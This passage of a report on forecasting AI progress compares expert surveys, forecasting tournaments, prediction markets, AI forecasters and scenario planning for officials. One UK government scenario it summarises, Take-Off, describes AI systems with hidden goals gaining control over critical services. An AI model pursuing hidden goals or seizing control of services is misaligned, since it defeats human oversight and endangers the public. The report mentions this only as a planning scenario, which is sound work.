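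Alexander thinks the earlier success may have been partly luck. If experts tend to say that a moderately hard problem is several years away, whatever the year, they will look accurate when the breakthrough happens to take that long. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's date slipped by three years. It would have slipped by six if experts had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

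The answers support his suspicion. Of the 32 median dates from 2022, 16 fall exactly five years after the survey and another six exactly ten years after. People who had worked out separate forecasts for poker, laundry and Lego would rarely agree on such round numbers. The experts were little better at predicting the order of the milestones than the dates. The correlation between when they expected AI to reach a milestone and when it did was only 0.1 to 0.2.

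All this grading stops in mid-2023. Fifteen of the 2016 forecasts had a median date of 2026, so they were not yet due when Alexander checked.

### What survives from the 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions are a different kind of evidence because nobody sampled the people who made them. Most are statements that people chose to make in public, and someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has less reason to write about it.

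Grace's 2016 correction invalidated the finding that experts were no different from non-experts. In a post for AI Impacts, she explains how she identified the misread column. Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", which matched the number of experts in the paper, and the other 33 matched the number of non-experts. She found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group.

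The comparison unintentionally showed that predictions based on expert authority looked much like the rest. Grace doubts that this means much. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, makes about the same prediction whether or not he mentions trends in hardware.

Two other results hold up: the wide disagreement between individual predictions, and their tendency to fall 10 to 25 years ahead. That tendency varies by group, as Armstrong's full set of regrouped figures shows:

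| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ, roughly the opposite of the original finding. People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, which alone could produce the difference, so it doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. AI Impacts guesses that choosing people from optimistic groups makes median predictions around two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements makes them earlier by less than another decade.

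AI Impacts still thinks such predictions may be informative, because their combined distribution can be useful even when individual ones are far off. If one person says 2030 and another says 2090, at least one is wrong by 30 years or more, but a range covering both may be sensible. Disagreement among respondents is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a survey. The combined distribution could still be wrong, though, because everyone could be wrong in the same direction, as the 2022 respondents were about ChatGPT.

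The RAND report repeated the original finding in April 2026. This is an easy mistake to make, because the claim is on the first page of Armstrong and Sotala's paper and the correction is in a blog post. According to the report's preface, language models did most of the drafting and human researchers checked the facts.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, designed a survey that avoids some of these problems. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and puts new questions about AI to the same group of more than 300 experts every month for three years, so changes in their answers are less likely to come from new respondents. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. It scores the answers as events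 unfold, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

The spread of the panel's forecasts is as informative as the medians, because a single average would hide how much informed people disagree. The median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. But the experts disagreed widely about a fairly specific event, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040. According to the RAND report, a quarter of them gave this at least an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it at most 30%.

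LEAP was carefully designed but still had a problem with wording. The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But titotal, who had also criticized the *AI 2027* models in detail, pointed out that the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

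The figure is a forecast of the share of panellists who will describe progress as rapid, so it should not be read as the experts' probability of rapid progress. If every panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to describe it as rapid, all of them will answer 23%. Someone who sees a 23% chance that AI will do everything in the rapid scenario, and that the whole panel will then choose it, will also answer 23%. The published summary does not distinguish these two beliefs.

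The panel's dates for AGI need similar care. The institute published new ones in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

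Because of that condition, the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI is later than 2050. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and thinks that if it comes by then it is equally likely to come before or after 2050, sees only a 40% chance of it by 2050.

This further widens the gap with the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents in December 2024 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task, including physical ones, by 2042. The LEAP experts gave a later date, even though they answered more than a year later and were asked about AI that did not need to do physical work. The harder target should have the later date, so the difference must come from the experts, the wording or both. Superforecasters and experts also disagreed about AI's risks in the institute's 2022 tournament, even after months of discussion.

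### What a survey can measure

A good survey can show whether a belief is common among the people it covers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. Whatever the true risk is, these answers show that the worry is common among AI researchers, or at least among those who reply to surveys.

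Changes in belief are harder to measure. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few more people choose the higher answer. On AI Impacts' general question about extinction, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but it would have been below 10% if two in every hundred of the 2024 respondents had said 5% instead of 10%. The mean was about 18%, because a minority gave very high answers. Comparing the full spread of answers in each year is better than comparing a single number.

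Surveys are weakest as evidence of when something will happen. Even on narrow milestones a few years away, AI researchers forecast well in one round and badly in the next, and nobody could have told in advance which round to trust. Nobody has scored forecasts of human-level AI, and respondents have given dates half a century apart for nearly the same event. An official can learn a lot from a survey about whether AI researchers consider human-level AI possible within ten years, but the median answer is only one rough input for judging whether it will arrive by then. The reasons experts give in interviews or Delphi rounds may be more useful for that judgment because other people can check them.

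## Using forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and AI forecasters

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about events that nobody can check for decades, and few people go back to grade the answers that can already be checked. Forecasting tournaments are designed to grade predictions, so the organisers ask only questions that will have a clear answer, record every probability and rank forecasters by accuracy.

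### How a tournament works

Suppose the organisers want to know how fast AI is improving at mathematics.

1. They write a question with resolution criteria, such as whether Epoch AI's website will list a system that scores at least 90% on a named test by 30 June 2027. They also decide what happens if the website closes or the test changes.
2. Participants give probabilities, often with reasons, and can usually revise them until the question closes.
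3. The organisers combine the probabilities, often by taking the median.
4. Once the answer is known, they score each participant and the combined forecast.

Combining forecasts helps because the Brier score of a mean forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. If three people say 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, where lower is better. Those scores average 0.117, while the mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. Averaging therefore helps most when people disagree, but it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

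### What Tetlock's work established

From 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. Tetlock and Mellers called the most accurate one or two percent of the volunteers superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.146, a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters.

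All forecasters were less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, an advantage of about eight months.

There is little evidence about forecasts over longer periods. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997, some of them for 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Nuclear proliferation and borders both change slowly, so past frequencies are a fair guide to them, but may be a poorer guide to AI.

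### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of forecasters on questions about AI and other global risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that participants first forecast alone, then in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who argued and forecast again.

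The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do that for questions about 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages participants to think carefully about each other's arguments, but it rewards agreement whether or not the group is right.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. On four about AI, the institute compared the probabilities each group had given to what happened. Its results are in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

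| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question asked for a year, but it can be scored as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would reach gold level by July 2025. It did, so the superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

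The two scores look similar because the Brier score barely separates forecasts near 0%. The difference is larger for someone making plans, because the superforecasters gave the event about one chance in 43 and the experts gave it about one in 12.

The experts did better on all four questions, but this is closer to one success than to four, since all the questions depended on how fast language models improved. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields but were more accurate only on AI, so their AI results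 may owe as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes a similar result from Tetlock's earlier research, in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation.

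The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than their individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The tournament as a whole did not meet the standard for trust set out at the start, which is that a tool should be calibrated and beat a simple baseline.

The institute also checked whether people who forecast well in the short term held particular views about the distant future. This mattered because the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If the most accurate people had mostly shared one view, that would have been a reason to adopt it, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero.

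More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both excellent and almost indistinguishable when averaged over many questions. If he has, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83.

### Metaculus and its dates for AGI

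Metaculus is a public website where anyone can give probabilities without betting money. It publishes a combined forecast that gives more weight to recent answers. Its record on AI is better than most, though short. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting forecasts of benchmark scores. Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13% by mid-2022, and it reached about 50%.

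*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises two years of this work. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters gave forecasts that were too low by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. These results are some reason to prefer Metaculus for a benchmark question a year ahead, but they are weak evidence about AGI because the contest covered only a few questions, all short-term.

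The most quoted Metaculus question on AI is about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. The median answer moved from around 2031 at the start of 2025 to around 2033 in early 2026, although AI systems' time horizons were growing quickly. The group of forecasters had partly changed, and those who stayed may have paid more attention to the details of the question.

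The question's definition of general AI matters a lot. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. The question could stay open even after AI had taken over most office work, because no robot could build the car or because nobody had run the conversation test. A companion question about "weakly general" AI replaces the car task with an old video game, and forecasters give it an earlier date.

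Each extra condition can push the date back. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance that AI will pass the conversation test by 2032 and an even chance that it will build the car by then. The chance of both is 25% if the two are unrelated and 50% if one always comes with the other. The published date therefore depends partly on how closely forecasters expect robotics to keep up with language models, which the person quoting the date may never have considered. Bostrom's question has no list of tests, but it requires forecasters to predict one man's judgement.

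### Why markets are weak on distant questions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to profit by buying it, and such purchases push the price up. The price can therefore serve as an estimate of the event's probability.

Prediction markets work reasonably well for near-term events with many traders. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, with superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races on the day before the vote. Counting the undecided Alaska race as a Democratic win, the market scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.086, where lower is better. Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, sells forecasts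 and so has a commercial interest in this result. About three-quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where Democrats won and the superforecasters had been more confident that they would. A single national swing could explain all three wins, so they may not be independent evidence of the superforecasters' skill.

Over long periods, the cost of tying up money makes prediction market prices a poor measure of what traders believe. For example, a contract might pay $1 in 2045 if AGI exists by then, and every trader might put the chance at 60%. A dollar invested elsewhere at 5% a year would grow to about $2.53 by 2045, so a 60% chance of $1 is worth about 24 cents today, and nobody will pay more. The opposite contract, which pays if AGI does not exist, is worth about 16 cents, so nobody will bet against AGI until the first contract costs at least 84 cents. Any price between 24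 and 84 cents could persist, even though everyone agrees on 60%.

A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' stakes. But a trader who expects AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, also has little reason to want a dollar that arrives afterwards. Betting money also gives traders a reason to exploit badly worded questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* criticizes resolution criteria that don't match what people think they are betting on, and mentions rare cases of traders threatening journalists. Metaculus avoids the problems of betting money, but its users still wait decades to learn whether they were right.

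### The dispute over AI forecasters

Since 2024, AI systems have gone from clearly worse than good human forecasters to roughly level with them on some tests. Most are ordinary language models inside a program that breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, puts the question to several models and combines their answers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used one built by FutureSearch to forecast whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It went through 212 sources in five minutes and gave a probability of 7%, at a price of $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is some evidence that the forecasts are sound, though it could also arise if all three had read the same articles.

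Alexander argued in July 2026 that the best AI forecasters and the best human forecasters had become too close to tell apart. Some of his evidence was about profits, including a developer's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Profits are poor evidence of accuracy because they also depend on speed, as Alexander acknowledges, and because people hear less about the systems that lost money.

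Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published stronger evidence from ForecastBench, a test it runs. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

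Good Judgment disputed both claims. Its head, Warren Hatch, points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the machines and the superforecasters on ForecastBench never answered the same questions. The institute had collected the human forecasts in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with machine forecasts on later questions. It had listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company usually has forecasters work in teams and update their forecasts.

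*Not So Fast* also suggests that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost perfectly. In August, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what score a forecaster would get by copying. The benchmark's index runs from 0 to 100, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores about 50.

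| Forecaster, on market questions | Index score |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, shown the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, though the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved questions. ForecastBench therefore supports the institute's cautious claim of likely parity, but it provides little evidence that machines can forecast well without a market price to start from. Most questions about AI's long-term effects have no such price.

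### People and machines on the same questions

Metaculus has run the kind of contest that Hatch asked for, although with its own best forecasters, called Pros, instead of Good Judgment's. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring season. Ten Pros answered 99 questions that AI systems also answered, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the machines. It then compared the median of the Pros with the median of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the score is:

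score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave a 60% probability to what happened and the Pros gave 70%, the bots score −15. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, completes the series.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
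| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that the Pros had won every season by a large margin, but the two later results have made that argument outdated.

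These results don't establish that the bots are as good as the Pros. The 95% interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With results that noisy, Metaculus would need about 1,300 shared questions to make a one-point gap statistically significant, which would take more than four years at 99 questions every four months. Pros took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, because a combined forecast can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best ones.

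The Metaculus Cup is a separate, open contest in which people and bots compete for points over about four months. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The next one runs until 1 January 2027.

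People again underestimated AI forecasters. In early July, Metaculus users put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15%. In a LEAP survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Five months later, the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many of those forecasters thought an early win would mean little.

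### Whether better forecasters lift the limits

Machine forecasters remove cost as a limit. A panel of human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, so until recently few organisations consulted one. A planner can now ask a machine a hundred questions for a few dollars each and repeat them whenever the news changes. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers rarely know what to do with a single probability. They need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and cheap forecasts make that practical to explore.

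The most useful questions of this kind are conditional, and the evidence on those is poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster says that a serious AI accident is more likely if governments start licensing large training runs. That could be true only because governments would start licensing after seeing signs of danger. The institute is studying the difference between correlation and causation with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

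Tests with quick answers also favour habits that may fail over longer periods. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) warns that short-term forecasters learn to expect slow change, which is usually right over a few months but may be wrong over decades. Metaculus builds the same habit into its own bots by telling them in its standard prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

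For AI progress, that habit has failed even over short periods. According to Alexander, the best human and machine forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In late November, the newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof counts, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90. The proof might not count under strict resolution criteria, because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication.

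Alexander gives two explanations for this run of underestimates. Forecasters may have had one piece of bad luck that affected many questions, since AI's abilities tend to rise together. Or the usual method, which starts from past frequencies and adjusts a little, may work poorly for AI. If the second explanation is right, readers should adjust forecasts of AI progress upwards. But the combined forecast in the *AI 2025* survey was slightly too high on one benchmark, so raising every forecast could also cause errors. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem either. The institute's researchers told Alexander that the forecaster then just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what fast progress would lead to.

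Some error will remain however good the forecasters become. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of people's remaining error is due to chance. Results from the next year or two should test this, because Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would pass its Pro forecasters by mid-2027.

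No current result tests forecasts many years ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most resolved ForecastBench questions had short time spans. AI makes a new experiment possible, in which researchers remove all knowledge of recent events from a system and have it forecast decades that are already over. This could quickly produce a long-range record, although AGI did not arrive in any past decade. A more immediate step, which RAND recommends, is to hold frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and keep separate records for each type of forecaster. Cheap machine forecasts would make these tournaments easier to run.

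Until such records exist, the ease of getting a number is a risk. Metaculus offers a tool called Autocast that gives a probability for any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the host and a Metaculus director use it to estimate the probability that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The answer looks like a forecast of next month's oil price, and a reader can't tell from the number that only the oil forecast has a track record.

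Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chances of a US–China treaty his allies were working towards, which would slow down AI and be enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He set the answers aside because the question was unlike those the systems had been tested on, and admitted that he was rejecting AI forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview. His reason was sound, but it would have been more credible if he had given it before seeing the numbers. Anyone planning to consult an AI forecaster can decide in advance which questions are similar enough to those it has been tested on, and then accept its answers to them even when they are unwelcome.

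## Building a set of scenarios that widens the range

An official who wants to know how AI will change a benefits agency by 2035 can get more from scenarios than from a forecast. Planners usually write several scenarios that differ sharply, because readers may mistake a single one for a prediction, as many did with *AI 2027*.

### What Wack wanted from scenarios

Herman Kahn began writing scenarios at RAND in the 1950s, before he co-wrote the 1967 list of innovations. He described possible futures, including nuclear war, in the voice of someone living in them. In 1971 Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, began adapting the method for business.

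Wack explained his aims in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. He thought managers judged every new fact against a picture of the world that they had built up over their careers and seldom examined. Managers learned little from Shell's first scenarios, which used higher and lower figures for the obvious uncertainties but left that picture unchanged. Wack then asked what would have to be true for the picture to be right. Around 1970, oil companies expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. That could happen only if, among other things, exporting countries kept increasing production to meet their customers' demand, even though several would soon earn more than they could usefully spend.

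One can similarly ask someone who expects AI progress to stop soon what would run out and why nobody would find a way around it.

Wack also wanted planners to separate what was uncertain from what past events had already determined. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will flood within days, so every scenario for those towns should include a flood.

### Crossing two factors

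The simplest procedure gives four scenarios:

1. State the decision and the year.
2. List everything that could change the outcome, including things that have nothing to do with AI.
3. Set aside whatever will be much the same in any future, and include it in every scenario.
4. From the rest, choose two factors that matter a lot and are hard to predict.
5. Give each factor two contrasting outcomes and cross them.
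6. For each of the four combinations, write down how the world got there and what follows for the decision.

For the benefits agency, the two factors might be what AI can do and whether citizens accept its decisions.

| | Citizens accept AI decisions | Citizens reject AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI can decide only simple claims | Staff move to the hard claims and the queue shrinks | The agency pays for systems it hardly dares to use |
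| AI can decide any claim | Few staff remain, and few of them could spot a bad decision | AI makes fewer mistakes than staff did, but appeals swamp the agency |

The bottom right-hand box is probably the most useful, because an agency that had planned only for better or worse technology might never have considered that a more accurate system could bring it more appeals.

Four scenarios are easy to remember, but two factors leave out a great deal. For instance, this table doesn't vary who supplies the AI, and an agency that depends on one foreign company faces different problems from one with many suppliers. The method also works badly if the two factors are correlated. If citizens accept AI decisions whenever AI is good at making them, two of the scenarios become hard to believe, and the other two are just a good future and a bad one.

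### Checking combinations of several factors

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised in the 1940s, can handle more factors. The planner gives each factor a short list of possible states, finds the pairs of states that can't occur together, and removes every combination that contains such a pair. The agency's planner might use four factors:

| Factor | Possible states |
|---|---|
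| AI's ability | Plateau (too many errors on complicated claims); steady progress (as good as an average caseworker); take-off (better than the best caseworker) |
| Use in the agency | Drafting letters; deciding routine claims; deciding nearly all claims |
| Supply | A few foreign companies; many suppliers |
| Public response | Trust; division; hostility |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. To check them, the planner compares each state with every state of the other factors. Ability, use and response have three states each, so any two of them give 9 pairs. Supply has two states, so it gives 6 pairs with each of the other three factors. The total is 3 × 9 + 3 × 6 = 45 pairs.

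Checking 45 pairs is only slightly less work than reading 54 combinations, but the saving grows quickly with more factors. Eight factors with three states each would give 6,561 combinations but only 252 pairs.

Suppose the planner decides that an AI plateau can't occur alongside AI deciding nearly all claims. The other two factors can combine in 2 × 3 = 6 ways, so excluding that pair removes six combinations and leaves 48.

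The exclusion assumes that no government would hand decisions to a system that wasn't good enough. Australia's government did something close to that in the 2010s with Robodebt, an automated scheme that sent welfare recipients unlawful demands for debts many of them did not owe. A planner who wants to widen the range should exclude pairs whose parts contradict each other and keep those that merely seem unlikely. Writing down the reason for each exclusion lets other people challenge it.

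Nobody can plan for 48 futures, so the planner still has to choose a few. One way is to count the factors on which two scenarios differ, and look for a set in which even the most similar pair differs on as many as possible. The following four would do:

| Scenario | AI's ability | Use | Supply | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap Clerk | Plateau | Routine claims | Many suppliers | Division |
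| Locked Cupboard | Take-off | Drafting letters | A few companies | Hostility |
| Tenant | Steady progress | Nearly all claims | A few companies | Division |
| Open Door | Take-off | Nearly all claims | Many suppliers | Trust |

Any two of these scenarios differ on at least three of the four factors, and Cheap Clerk and Locked Cupboard differ on all four. Supply has only two states, so in any set of three or more scenarios, at least two must have the same supply state and can differ on at most three factors.

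The agency shouldn't use uncertain forecasts about the AI industry to decide which futures to consider. For example, a planner who thought very powerful AI was bound to come from a few rich companies might also have excluded take-off with many suppliers, which would have removed nine more combinations, including Open Door.

### The British sets

The UK government used this method to prepare for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the process. Staff and experts listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five factors: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. They took two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted to find the five most varied and interesting.

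The office left new UK government policies out of its scenarios so that officials could add their own and see how they performed. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take new policy. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses in a plan. But strict safeguards will usually look worthwhile when something goes wrong in every scenario, and officials can't use such a set to find out what drawbacks the safeguards would have if things went well.

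The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the set in June. It treats job losses as a sixth factor, so that a scenario can have widespread use of AI without mass unemployment. The five new scenarios follow three paths for AI's capability:

- Progress slows. In Slow Burn, organisations restrict AI and little changes in the economy. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries have AI close to the best, and criminals use it widely.
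- Progress continues. In Augmented Growth, people keep control of most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces many office workers and much of the profit goes abroad.
- Progress takes off. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and systems with hidden goals gain control over critical services.

The office added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. The set still has no scenario in which AI stays at about its 2026 level, because even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than that. It also has no scenario like the Locked Cupboard, in which AI is extremely capable but people hardly use it. The office acknowledges that such a future is possible and that it generally assumed better AI would mean more use.

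Neither set gives probabilities. The 2026 report treats estimating likelihood as outside its scope and argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the possible outcomes or how likely they are, and more data won't settle the matter. Probabilities for the five scenarios also wouldn't add up to 100%, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several.

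Assigning probabilities to the three paths would make more sense, since the paths barely overlap. The report's findings also include some judgements of likelihood, such as the forecast that a few companies will keep dominating the most advanced AI, which makes Open Frontier look less likely than the others.

### Sets that vary only the pace of progress

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Their four scenarios range from stalled to accelerated progress. According to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios are based on expert opinion and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. The summary describes all four as plausible and doesn't rank them.

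The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, also came out in February 2026. It gives a range of possible paths to 2030 rather than full stories. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The report describes all of these as plausible and gives no odds, because the evidence doesn't show which of these factors will have the most effect.

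| Set | What varies | Main futures left out | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | New UK policy; largely good futures | None: the set is for testing plans |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | The same five, plus job losses | New UK policy; a true plateau | None: deep uncertainty |
| OECD, February 2026 | Pace of AI progress | Different social and political responses to the same AI | None: all four plausible |
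| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Pace of AI progress | Different social and political responses to the same AI | None: the evidence doesn't decide |

The three sets from 2026 cover a similar span of AI progress, but they aren't independent. The OECD paper informed the International AI Safety Report, and the British report cites both. Hobbs was also among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence that AI progress will fall within that span.

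Scenarios that vary only the pace of progress are simple and easy to compare with data, but the same technology can have very different effects in different societies. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) illustrates this with the atomic bomb, which arrived at the end of a world war and then shaped a long standoff between two blocs. If physicists had made the same discoveries a decade or so earlier, countries could have built the bomb during the Great Depression, while Germany was rearming and Japan was expanding into China. Someone in 1930 with an excellent scenario of the bomb's technical development would still have needed scenarios of the world it would arrive in.

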